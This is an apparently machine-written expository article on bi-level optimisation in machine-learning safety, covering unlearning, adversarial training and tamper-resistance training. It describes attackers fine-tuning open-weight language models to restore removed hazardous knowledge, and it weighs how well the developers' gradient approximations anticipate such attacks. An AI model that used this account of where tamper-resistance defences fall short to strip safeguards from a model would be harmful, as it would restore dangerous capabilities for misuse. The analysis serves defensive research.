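# Bi-level optimisation in machine learning safety: preservation objectives and adversarial objectives

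## What a bi-level problem is

Bi-level optimisation deals with nested problems, in which one searches for the best value of one quantity while requiring another quantity in the calculation to solve a second optimisation problem. Economists and engineers have long used it to model a decision-maker who must account for someone else's best response. Researchers in machine learning safety use it to train models that withstand attacks, and to remove knowledge from a model without damaging related knowledge.

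A company that has trained a large language model might plan to publish its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model continues a text, and then find in tests that the model has absorbed knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The company would have to remove that knowledge and keep the rest, including ordinary biology. It would also have to expect some people who download the weights to train them further to restore the knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, after earlier work had shown that a handful of further training steps could remove existing safeguards. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and a limited budget, for example 500 training steps. They excluded attackers prepared to spend a large share of the original training cost, since they could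 simply train a model without safeguards. They also noted that overwriting the weights with noise would make the model highly resistant to tampering but useless.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. A gradient step moves the weights a little in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and training consists of many such steps. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specific dataset. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) defines unlearning as selectively removing the influence of specific training data from a trained model. The developer uses a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything worth keeping.

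The usual method adds the two losses, using a fixed weight λ to balance them. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that, at every weight tested, the combined training step kept switching between favouring the forget loss and the retain loss. The sum also doesn't account for someone fine-tuning the model after release. A bi-level problem can express both an order of priority between two aims and a sequence of moves.

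### The general form

Write x for the outer variable and y for the inner one. The problem is then:

minimise F(x, y∗(x)) over x, where y∗(x) minimises G(x, y) over y.

F is the outer loss and G is the inner loss. To evaluate a candidate x, one must first solve the inner problem it defines. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) states the form with constraints on both levels. Like most of the literature, it uses "upper" and "lower" interchangeably with "outer" and "inner".

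The oldest example, and still the clearest, is two companies that sell the same good at a price that falls as total output rises (Salas, 2025, *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*). Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total output. If the companies decide simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one company, the leader, commits first, knowing how the other will react. The follower's best reply to an output of x is y∗ = (12 − x)/2. The leader substitutes this reply into its own profit, finds that producing 6 is best, and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. If the leader had treated the follower's output as fixed at 4, it would have stayed at 4 itself. Its gain comes entirely from counting the effect of x on y∗. The gradient of the outer loss that includes this effect is called the hypergradient.

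The notation y∗(x) assumes that the inner problem has exactly one solution. Salas gives a small example where this fails. The leader minimises |x| + y, and the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. At x = 0, every y in the range is a best reply. Under the optimistic convention, the follower picks the solution that is best for the leader, so x = 0 is optimal and the leader's objective is 0. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader, so the objective at x = 0 is 1 and the problem has no exact solution. The leader can bring the objective as close to 0 as it likes by choosing a tiny negative x, but can never reach 0. Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, observe that most studies take the optimistic version because it is easier to handle. That is an awkward default when the follower is an attacker. Much machine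 learning work instead runs a fixed number of gradient steps on the inner problem and differentiates through whatever solution those steps reach, as Zhu and Boedecker describe. Any resulting guarantee applies only to that solution.

Solving a bi-level problem exactly is impractical. *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization* (Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, 2021) reports that the problem is strongly NP-hard even when all losses and constraints on both levels are linear, and that checking whether a given point is locally optimal is also NP-hard. For a neural network, the inner problem is in practice approximated with a few gradient steps.

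Bi-level optimisation has origins in economics and operations research. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934), the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the standard model of two competing firms by letting one anticipate the other's reaction, and bi-level problems are still called Stackelberg games. Bracken and McGill's *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (1973) introduced the idea to mathematical programming. Kleinert and colleagues trace its first application there to the military problem of finding the cheapest mix of weapons. Machine learning began using bi-level optimisation in the mid-2000s to tune hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training starts. The inner problem trains the model under given settings, and the outer problem adjusts the settings to lower the loss on held-out data. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter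 Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) put gradient-based tuning and meta-learning into one framework. In meta-learning, the inner problem adapts a model to a single task, and the outer problem looks for shared parameters that make such adaptation easy.

### Three structures under one name

In a min-max problem, the inner loss is the exact negative of the outer loss, G = −F. The standard example is adversarial training of image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier misclassify an image by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this. The inner problem is to find, for each training image, the permitted perturbation that raises the training loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower that same loss. In *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang,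 Khanduri and colleagues (2023) regard min-max problems as much simpler than the general case. When the inner problem has no constraints, the outer loss has zero gradient with respect to y at the inner solution, so the follower's reaction does not contribute to the outer gradient.

In the general leader-follower problem, the two players still control separate variables, but their losses can be unrelated. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rewrote adversarial training in this form, with an attack loss that the designer may choose freely. Choosing the negated training loss recovers the min-max problem, but that loss suits the attacker poorly. The defender wants to reduce the share of misclassified inputs, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Training therefore replaces it with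 a smooth loss that is an upper bound on it. Minimising this loss works for the defender because a low upper bound forces the error to be low as well, but an attacker can raise the loss while the input is still classified correctly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual substitution voids all guarantees on the robustness of the trained classifier. In its remedy, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates, the defender still minimises an upper bound on the error, while the attacker maximises a continuous reformulation of the error itself.

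A developer that publishes its model's weights also faces a leader-follower problem. Here x is the released weights and y is the weights after an attacker fine-tunes them. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the attacker an ordinary fine-tuning loss. The developer's outer loss has one term for how harmful the attacked model is and another for how useful the released model remains. They found that the negative of the attacker's loss worked poorly as an outer loss, because it slowed the attacker only in the early steps of fine-tuning, after which the attacker recovered quickly.

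Taken literally, however, the general form fits this case badly because the attacker's loss depends only on the attacked weights. An attacker who solved the inner problem completely would reach the same minimum from any starting point, so the developer's choice of x would not affect y∗. The released weights matter only because the attack starts from them and stops early. The attack budget is therefore part of the inner problem's definition, and changing it from 50 steps to 500 changes the problem the developer is solving.

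In a simple bi-level problem there is only one variable, and both losses act on it:

minimise F(θ) over θ, where θ must be one of the minimisers of G.

*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) records two meanings of "simple" for bi-level problems. Some authors call a problem simple if the inner constraints do not depend on x. Such a problem still has two variables and is still hard to solve. Others use the word only for problems in which x does not appear at all, which leaves one variable. Unlearning papers use it in this second sense.

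Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate a bi-level problem with a single number θ. The inner loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| is lowest everywhere between −1 and 1, while the outer loss (θ − 2)² is lowest at 2. Since θ must minimise the inner loss, the answer is 1, the point in the interval where the outer loss is lowest. They use the example to distinguish the bi-level form from a weighted sum, but the weighted sum does better here than they acknowledge. With weight λ on the inner loss, the sum has its minimum at 2 − λ for weights below 1, and at exactly 1 for every weight from 1 upwards. A large enough weight therefore gives the bi-level answer, because the inner loss has a sharp corner at 1. With a smooth loss that is flat on the same interval, such as the squared distance to it, the minimum moves to (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which lies outside the interval however large λ becomes.

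A simple bi-level problem gives priority to the inner level, unlike a Stackelberg game, where the leader has the outer level and benefits from it. In a simple bi-level problem, the outer loss only selects among the inner problem's solutions, so it has no effect if there is just one.

### Who owns which level

Most recent bi-level work on unlearning puts forgetting in the inner problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues do so because they consider a failure to remove sensitive information unacceptable but some loss of general ability tolerable. Asif and Amiri (2025) reason the same way in *OFMU*. Their inner problem maximises the loss on the forget set, with a penalty that keeps the forgetting gradient from aligning with the retention gradient, and their outer problem restores performance on the retain set. Researchers also use forgetting-first unlearning to test general-purpose solvers, as in *Stochastic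 Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (2026). Toufikuzzaman and colleagues reverse the arrangement in BLADE, which runs several gradient steps on the retain set and then takes one forgetting step.

| Setting | Inner problem | Outer problem | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attacker: perturb the input | Developer: lower the loss on perturbed inputs | Min-max, or leader-follower if the attack has its own loss | Zhang and colleagues (2022) |
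| Tamper-resistance training | Attacker: fine-tune the released weights | Developer: keep the attacked model harmless and the released model useful | Leader-follower | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Forgetting-first unlearning | Developer: forget | Developer: retain | Simple | Reisizadeh and colleagues; Asif and Amiri |
| Preservation-first unlearning | Developer: retain | Developer: forget, within a limit on the retain loss | One variable, with a looser priority | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues |

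"Adversarial" is a natural word for all four settings, but it covers two different relations, and only adversarial training and tamper-resistance training involve an attacker. A forget loss conflicts with a retain loss because the same weights carry both kinds of knowledge, so damaging one tends to damage the other. A single developer chooses both losses and would prefer that they didn't conflict. An attacker is a separate party with their own objective, who acts after the developer has finished and whose methods the developer has to guess.

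An attacker and a developer can optimise the same loss in opposite directions. An attacker who wants to recover weapons knowledge lowers the cross-entropy on weapons-related text, as in ordinary language-model training. A developer who unlearns by gradient ascent, the crudest method, raises it. Telling their objectives apart therefore requires knowing who is optimising the loss and whether they are raising or lowering it.

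"Inner" likewise refers to a level's position, not its purpose. BLUR (Reisizadeh and colleagues) puts forgetting in the inner level and retention in the outer one, and reports that swapping them worked less well on the data tested. BLADE (Toufikuzzaman and colleagues) defends the swapped order. The two papers also use the inner level for different reasons. BLUR uses it to give forgetting strict priority, so the model must forget and retention gets whatever freedom is left. BLADE uses it for the extra training steps, and argues that because forgetting is destructive, the loop that runs several times for every outer step should be the one that repairs the model. BLADE also doesn't hold the model to the lowest possible retain loss. The forgetting step can move away from that minimum as long as the retain loss stays under a set budget.

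## How the outer gradient is computed and approximated

In the example of the two companies, the leader earned more only because it accounted for how the follower would react. A developer who trains a model against a simulated attacker must also account for how the attacker would react to changes in the model's billions of weights. This requires the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer objective with the effect of that reaction included. An exact formula exists, but nobody can evaluate it for a large network, so developers approximate it. Some of the approximations amount to training against a different attacker.

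### The exact formula

The outer loss F depends on x directly and also through the inner solution y∗(x). The chain rule gives a term for each:

hypergradient = ∇x F + (dy∗/dx)ᵀ ∇y F

Here ∇x F is the gradient with y held fixed, ∇y F is the gradient with x held fixed, and dy∗/dx is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which the inner solution changes with x. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call the two terms the direct and the indirect gradient. The direct gradient is easy to compute but sometimes useless. For example, weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, does not appear in the validation loss. Its direct gradient is therefore zero, and an algorithm that ignored the indirect gradient would never adjust it. Both terms matter in tamper-resistance training, because the usefulness of the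 released model depends directly on the released weights, while the harmfulness of the attacked model depends on them only through the attack.

The implicit function theorem supplies the missing Jacobian. At the inner solution the inner gradient is zero, so ∇y G(x, y∗(x)) = 0. This holds for every x, which means that the left-hand side does not change as x changes:

∇²yx G + ∇²yy G · dy∗/dx = 0

The matrix ∇²yy G is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the inner loss and describes how it curves around the solution. The matrix ∇²yx G holds the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the inner gradient changes when x changes. Solving for the Jacobian and substituting gives the formula from which Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, start:

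hypergradient = ∇x F − ∇²xy G · (∇²yy G)⁻¹ · ∇y F

The example of the two companies can be used to check the formula. Each company minimises its negative profit, so the leader's loss is F = −x(12 − x − y) and the follower's is G = −y(12 − x − y). The Hessian of G in y is 2, the mixed derivative is 1, and ∇y F is x. When both companies produce 4, the direct gradient is zero, so a leader that treats the follower's output as fixed stays there. But the indirect gradient is −1 × ½ × 4 = −2, so producing more lowers the leader's loss. At the leader's best output of 6, the follower produces 3, and the direct gradient of 3 cancels the indirect gradient of −3.

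The formula needs F to be differentiable, G to be twice differentiable, the inner gradient to be exactly zero at y∗, and the Hessian to have an inverse there. Kwon and colleagues satisfy these conditions by assuming that G is strongly convex in y, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Neural networks break this assumption because their loss is usually flat in some directions, and a Hessian with zero curvature in any direction has no inverse. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* that the inner gradient can also be zero at a maximum or a saddle point, where the inner player has not minimised G.

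The Hessian's size is the other obstacle. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so a single outer step would take about 10²⁷ operations. However, the formula can be evaluated without forming the whole matrix, using only its products with vectors. To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, one takes the inner product of the inner gradient with v and differentiates the result. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, note that such a Hessian-vector product takes only a small constant multiple of the time and memory needed for an ordinary gradient.

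### An attacker on a quadratic loss

A small example makes it possible to compare the approximations with the truth. The developer releases weights x. The attacker starts from them and takes K gradient steps of size η on a quadratic loss whose minimum lies at a. Along each of its main directions the loss is h(y − a)²/2, where h is the curvature, and one gradient step multiplies the distance to a by 1 − ηh. After K steps:

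y_K − a = (1 − ηh)^K (x − a), and so dy_K/dx = (1 − ηh)^K

This derivative is how far the attacked weights move when the developer shifts the released weights by one unit. For a general loss, it is a matrix. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, write it as a product of K factors I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian at the weights reached in each step.

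| Attack steps K | Steep direction, ηh = 0.1 | Flat direction, ηh = 0.001 | Ridge, ηh = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.995 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 0.0012 | 0.94 | 446 |
| 500 | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.61 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

In the steep direction, the attacker's data determine where the weight ends up, whatever value the developer gave it. The derivative vanishes because small changes to the released weights make almost no difference to the attacked model there, not because of numerical error. In the flat direction, the attacker barely moves the weight, so it stays close to the value the developer chose. On the ridge, the loss curves downwards, so two attackers who start close together drift further apart with every step, and the derivative explodes. A real attacker meets such curvature only on part of the path, since a loss that curved downwards everywhere would have no minimum. Even so, 64 steps are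 enough to multiply a small difference several hundred times.

In a neural network, moving the released weights can make the attacker's path flatter or lead it to a different minimum, which a developer would want to exploit. The example leaves this out because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere.

### Unrolling the attack

The most direct method differentiates through all K attack steps. The developer runs the attack, stores the weights after each step, and computes the gradient v of the outer loss at the final weights. Then, for each step from the last to the first, the developer replaces v with v − ηHv, where H is the Hessian at the weights stored for that step. After K replacements, v is the indirect gradient, and it is exact for an attacker who takes these K steps. The method needs K Hessian-vector products.

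Memory is the main constraint. One copy of a model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 64 copies take about a terabyte for the weights alone. On a four-layer image network, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that full unrolling filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card after roughly 16 inner steps. A developer can save memory by storing only some of the copies and recomputing the rest. Storing every √K-th copy roughly doubles the computing time, according to Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*.

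Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) took recomputation much further in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Their REPLAY algorithm divides a training run into k segments and stores only the training state at the start of each. It recovers missing states by rerunning the segments, which it divides again in the same way. All randomness must be fixed so that the reruns match the original. With k = 4, a run of 64 steps needs about 12 stored states and four passes through the training. Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through thousands of steps for models with billions of weights. They used these gradients to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, and the selected data gave better results than the full dataset.

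Exact gradients computed through standard training routines were often infinite, so exactness alone did not make them useful. The ridge in the example shows one way this can happen, because 1.1^K exceeds the largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic after about 930 steps. The remedy was to redesign the training routine until small changes in its settings produced smooth changes in the result, which could be checked with three training runs. A developer can do this for training it controls. But attackers choose their own optimiser and learning rate, so a simulated attack that has been smoothed in this way may not match any real one.

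*Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) tests unrolled hypergradient estimates on a problem whose true hypergradient has a formula. It compares the two at 225 values of the outer variable, with 100 random starting points for the inner problem at each. The estimates agreed well with the true direction at first but became less accurate as the number of inner steps grew, until some exceeded the true gradient by several orders of magnitude. A version without the Hessian terms was more stable.

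Truncated unrolling backpropagates through only the last L of the K inner steps, which reduces both the memory and the number of Hessian-vector products from K to L. Shaban and colleagues proved that, for a strongly convex inner loss, the resulting error in the outer gradient shrinks exponentially as L grows. They tested the method on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them with wrong labels. The outer problem was to learn a weight for each image. With 100 inner steps, backpropagating through only the last step gave a test accuracy of 87.5%, the last five gave 88.1%, and all 100 gave 88.3%. The truncated version ran about twice as fast as the full one.

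That result does not apply to an attacker. An image's weight enters the inner loss at every step, so most of its influence comes through the last few steps, but released weights enter the computation only at the start. If the backward pass stops before reaching the start, the formula of Shaban and colleagues gives an indirect gradient of exactly zero. The variant that Zhang, Mountain and colleagues describe avoids this by setting the Hessian to zero in the early steps, so that the gradient passes through them unchanged. With L = 8 and K = 64, it gives 0.43 in the steep direction (the true value is 0.0012), 0.99 in the flat one (true value 0.94) and 2.1 on the ridge (true value 446).

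Zhang, Mountain and colleagues shorten the product differently. Multiplying out the K factors gives the identity, minus η times the sum of all the Hessians, plus terms with two Hessians, and so on. Their method keeps the terms with up to L Hessians and can compute many of them in parallel. With L = 1, the estimate in the example is 1 − Kηh, which is 0.936 in the flat direction and almost exactly right. In the steep direction it is −5.4, which has the wrong sign, and L = 8 gives 17.5. The expansion suits the short adaptation runs of meta-learning, where Kηh stays small. It is less suited to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where Kηh can be large.

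### First-order and straight-through estimates

The estimate that needs the least computation drops every Hessian and keeps only the identity. The developer runs the attack, computes the gradient of the outer loss at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the released weights. This requires no stored path and no second derivatives. The estimate still contains some information about the attack, since the developer evaluates the gradient at the attacked weights, but it ignores how those weights depend on the released weights. In the quadratic example, it uses a factor of 1 in every direction, for any number of steps.

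The idea became popular through MAML, a meta-learning method in which the shared parameters are the starting weights for a few gradient steps on each task. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) found that leaving out the second derivatives gave nearly the same accuracy on a standard image test and made the network computation about 33% faster. They suggested that many second derivatives are close to zero because networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are almost linear over short distances. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) describes the shortcut as treating the inner gradients as constants.

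The accuracy gap between full and first-order MAML was sometimes larger. Rajeswaran and colleagues compiled published results for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. When a model had to distinguish 20 characters after seeing one example of each, full MAML reached 95.8% and the first-order version 89.4%. With five characters, the accuracies were 98.7% and 98.3%. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls the bias of first-order MAML irreducible. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) identifies conditions under which the extra error does not affect convergence.

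Tamirisa and colleagues extended the first-order estimate to language models. They wrote the attacked weights as the released weights plus a perturbation, and used a straight-through estimator for the perturbation. A straight-through estimator computes an operation normally in the forward pass and substitutes a simple derivative for it in the backward pass. They treated the perturbation as a constant, so the derivative of the attacked weights with respect to the released weights is the identity, as in first-order MAML. PATCHER, a defence from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), uses the same estimate, with an error bound that grows with the step size and the number of attack steps.

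The shortcut's success in meta-learning is weak evidence that it works against attackers. After five steps, the true derivative in the steep direction is still 0.59, so replacing it with 1 does little harm. After 64 steps, the same replacement overstates the developer's influence by a factor of about 850. The goals also differ. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that meta-learning looks for a starting point close to good solutions for many tasks, whereas a defender wants one far from what the attacker wants.

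Suppose the outer loss at the attacked weights has a gradient of 1 in each of the three directions. The true hypergradient is then (0.0012, 0.94, 446), which points almost entirely along the ridge. The first-order estimate is (1, 1, 1), about 55 degrees away. A small enough descent step using the estimate would still lower the outer loss, because all three components of the true hypergradient are positive.

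That reassurance no longer holds when the outer loss has a direct term, as it does in tamper-resistance training. Suppose that in the steep direction the retain loss has a gradient of −0.5, so the released model becomes more useful as the weight increases. The harm term has a gradient of 1 at the attacked weights, which favours decreasing the weight. The true hypergradient is 0.0012 − 0.5, or about −0.5, so the developer should increase the weight. The first-order estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the developer decreases it instead. This makes the released model less useful in exchange for protection that the attack almost entirely undoes.

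Shaban and colleagues proved a related result for truncated unrolling. Their guarantee of convergence to a point where the true hypergradient is zero requires that the direct gradient not interfere strongly with the indirect one, and they constructed a problem in which convergence fails without that condition. In a two-dimensional demonstration, adding a direct term to the outer loss made one-step truncation converge to the wrong point. Backpropagating through more steps quickly reduced the error.

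### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation uses only the end point of the attacker's path, through the formula with the inverse Hessian. An attacker who converges to a unique minimum leaves the developer no influence. In the quadratic example, the factor (1 − ηh)^K goes to zero as K grows, provided the curvature is positive and the steps are not too large. The implicit formula also gives zero influence, because the mixed second derivative is zero. Lorraine and colleagues note that their implicit method does not straightforwardly apply to settings of the inner optimiser, since these do not change the inner loss. The released weights are such a setting for the attacker's optimiser.

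Rajeswaran and colleagues met the same problem in meta-learning and solved it by adding a proximal term, a penalty on the distance from the starting point. The inner loss becomes the attacker's loss plus (λ/2)‖y − x‖². In one direction of the example, the inner solution now satisfies h(y − a) + λ(y − x) = 0, which gives:

y∗ = (ha + λx)/(h + λ), and so dy∗/dx = λ/(h + λ)

The derivative no longer vanishes, however precisely the attacker solves the problem. In several dimensions, it is the matrix (I + H/λ)⁻¹. Setting ηλ = 0.2 gives a derivative of 0.67 in the steep direction, 0.995 in the flat direction and 2 on the ridge. On the ridge, λ must exceed the magnitude of the negative curvature, or the inner problem has no minimum.

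These moderate numbers come from modelling a different attacker, one who runs to convergence but is penalised for every departure from the released weights. Real attackers face no such penalty. Stopping after K steps also keeps the attacker near the start, but no single λ reproduces all three 64-step derivatives. Matching them would require ηλ to be about 0.00012 in the steep direction, 0.015 in the flat one and just over 0.1 on the ridge. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues mention more generally that, to second order, early stopping acts like a proximal term whose strength is a matrix that depends on the step size, the number of steps and the Hessian.

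Even with a proximal term, the developer must multiply a vector v by the inverse of the matrix I + H/λ. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which solves (I + H/λ)w = v through repeated Hessian-vector products. Memory use does not grow with the length of the attack or the number of iterations. The number of iterations needed grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In a synthetic regression problem, two iterations left a small error and five removed it. On the Omniglot test with 20 characters, the implicit method reached 94.5% accuracy with gradient descent in the inner problem and 96.2% with a stronger optimiser, compared with 89.4% for first-order MAML.

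Lorraine and colleagues use a Neumann series, which replaces the inverse with a sum of powers:

H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]

The first i terms correspond to unrolling i gradient steps around the inner solution, but the calculation uses the final weights throughout, so there is no need to store the earlier weights. The bias depends on the direction. In the example without a proximal term, 64 terms recover 99.9% of the inverse in the steep direction but only 6% in the flat one, and on the ridge the sum grows without limit. A proximal term with ηλ = 0.2 fixes both problems because it makes the total curvature well above zero everywhere.

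The series worked well in practice with very few terms. Lorraine and colleagues used the hypergradient to train a network that altered images to help an image classifier learn. Three terms gave a test accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 94.7% from three steps of unrolling. Replacing the inverse with the identity gave 94.1%, and leaving the image-altering network untrained gave 92.6%. The same researchers also tuned nearly 1.7 million regularisation settings of a small language model in about the time of one ordinary training run. That model had about 13 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than the language models that developers now want to protect.

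All these methods assume an inner solution that is at least nearly exact. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the error stays controllable if the inner problem with its proximal term is strongly convex and the solver gets close enough. But Shaban and colleagues argue that when the inner solution is only approximate, the implicit formula offers no control over the error and may not even give a direction in which the outer loss falls. Smaller inner problems are easier. For attacks on images, Zhang and colleagues derived the implicit term in closed form in their 2022 work on adversarial training. For large networks, *BROS* (2026) saves memory by updating the inner and auxiliary variables only in randomly chosen subspaces, and corrects the bias this would add to the hypergradient. Activations, the intermediate results stored for the backward pass, still take up memory.

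### Penalty and value-function methods

A final family of methods avoids second derivatives by restating the problem. Let G∗(x) be the lowest value that the inner loss can reach for a given x, known as the value function. Requiring y to solve the inner problem is the same as requiring G(x, y) − G∗(x) ≤ 0. One can then minimise a single loss over both variables, with a weight ρ that penalises any gap:

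F(x, y) + ρ[G(x, y) − G∗(x)]

The gradient of G∗ with respect to x is ∇x G at the inner solution y∗, because ∇y G is zero there and the change in y∗ as x varies contributes nothing. The gradient of the penalised loss therefore needs only first derivatives.

Kwon and colleagues turn this into a procedure with two copies of the inner variable. The first copy, z, moves down the inner loss G and approximates the true response y∗. The second, y, moves down F + ρG, so it settles slightly to the side that favours the outer loss. The outer variable then moves against

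∇x F(x, y) + ρ[∇x G(x, y) − ∇x G(x, z)]

The term in brackets avoids computing the inverse Hessian by perturbing the inner player's solution and measuring the difference. Since y balances ∇y F against ρ∇y G, it differs from the true response by approximately −(∇²yy G)⁻¹∇y F/ρ. Multiplying this displacement by ρ and by the mixed second derivative gives the indirect gradient.

The two-company example shows the size of the error. When the leader produces 4, the true response is z = 4, while y settles at 4 − 2/ρ. The estimated hypergradient is −2 − 2/ρ, compared with a true value of −2, so the estimate is −2.2 when ρ = 10 and −2.02 when ρ = 100. Kwon and colleagues prove that the bias falls in proportion to 1/ρ in general. But a large ρ makes the penalised loss change so sharply that training has to take smaller steps, so Kwon and colleagues start with a low ρ and raise it gradually.

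BOME, the method of Ye and colleagues, recalculates the weight at each step. By default it takes ten gradient steps on the inner loss and treats the result as a constant when it computes gradients. It then follows the outer gradient as closely as possible while ensuring that the gap in the inner loss keeps shrinking, and adds only as much of the inner gradient as this requires. A fixed weight would not work because the gap reaches its minimum of zero at every valid solution. Its gradient is therefore zero there, and no finite weight can make it balance a nonzero outer gradient.

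Avoiding second derivatives does not solve the problem of the converged attacker. If the attacker's loss does not contain x, both copies of ∇x G are zero, so the estimated influence is zero. With a proximal term the method gives a useful gradient, but the developer has to simulate two attackers, one who minimises the attack loss and one who also takes the developer's outer loss into account. Some penalty methods still use second derivatives. Asif and Amiri's unlearning method penalises the squared norm of the inner gradient, and differentiating that penalty takes a Hessian-vector product.

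Avoiding second derivatives takes more computation when gradients are noisy, as they are whenever training uses small batches of data. The first-derivative method in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) needs a number of gradient evaluations that grows roughly as ε⁻⁶ to bring the norm of the hypergradient below ε. Methods that use Hessian-vector products need roughly ε⁻⁴, under stronger assumptions. Halving ε therefore multiplies the work by about 64 for the first-derivative method and about 16 for the Hessian-vector methods.

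*Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Pan and Yang, 2026) establishes how much of this gap better algorithms could close. The number of evaluations its method needs grows as ε^(−4−2/p), where p measures how smooth the inner loss is in y, and the paper proves that no method restricted to noisy first derivatives can improve on that exponent. At p = 1 the rate is ε⁻⁶ again, and the disadvantage of lacking second derivatives fades only as the loss becomes smoother. The condition number κ can matter even more. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) proves a bound proportional to κ¹¹ε⁻⁶. The steep and flat directions of the example alone give a κ of 100, so κ¹¹ is 10²². This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical runs may need far fewer evaluations, but it offers little reassurance about networks with nearly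 flat directions.

### The choice for language models

The table shows each method applied to the 64-step attack. The last two rows use a proximal term with ηλ = 0.2, because without one both methods give a zero outer gradient when the attacker converges to a unique optimum.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | Steep / flat / ridge | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | 64 copies of the weights, or fewer with recomputation | 64 Hessian-vector products | 0.0012 / 0.94 / 446 | None for this attack |
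| Truncated unrolling, last 8 steps | 8 copies | 8 Hessian-vector products | 0.43 / 0.99 / 2.1 | Ignores curvature in the early steps |
| First-order or straight-through | None | None | 1 / 1 / 1 | Ignores all curvature |
| Implicit differentiation | Constant | One Hessian-vector product per solver iteration | 0.67 / 0.995 / 2 | Different attacker; inexact solutions |
| Penalty | A second copy of the inner variable | A second inner run | Approaches 0.67 / 0.995 / 2 | Different attacker; error of order 1/ρ |

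Tamirisa et al. and PATCHER both use the first-order estimate, probably because simulating an attack on a language model already takes a lot of computation and the estimate adds almost none. It also omits the long product of Hessians that can make the full gradient explode. This keeps the updates to a manageable size, but the developer does not know which changes to the released weights will survive the attack.

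Memory limits alone no longer force this choice. Engstrom and colleagues have differentiated exactly through thousands of training steps on models with billions of weights, so a developer could in principle do the same for a simulated attack of 64 or 500 steps. However, the computation would have to be repeated for every outer update. On a path with ridges, the exact derivative would also still explode, and more computing power does not help when the correct value is 5 × 10²⁰.

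## Losses that preserve and losses that attack

Even an accurate hypergradient reflects only the two losses the developer has chosen. In unlearning, one level has a preservation loss and the other has a forgetting loss. Most such losses depend on the probabilities the model gives to words. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Below, p is a probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the same probability under the original model.

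### Preservation losses

The most common preservation loss is cross-entropy on the retain set:

L = −log p(y|x), averaged over prompts x and answers y in the retain set

Cross-entropy loss on the retain set depends only on the probability of the words in the answer, so the model's other predictions can shift without changing the loss. It also keeps training the model on material it already handles well. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) argues that this further improvement is unnecessary, can overfit the model to the retain set, and makes it harder to lower the forgetting loss.

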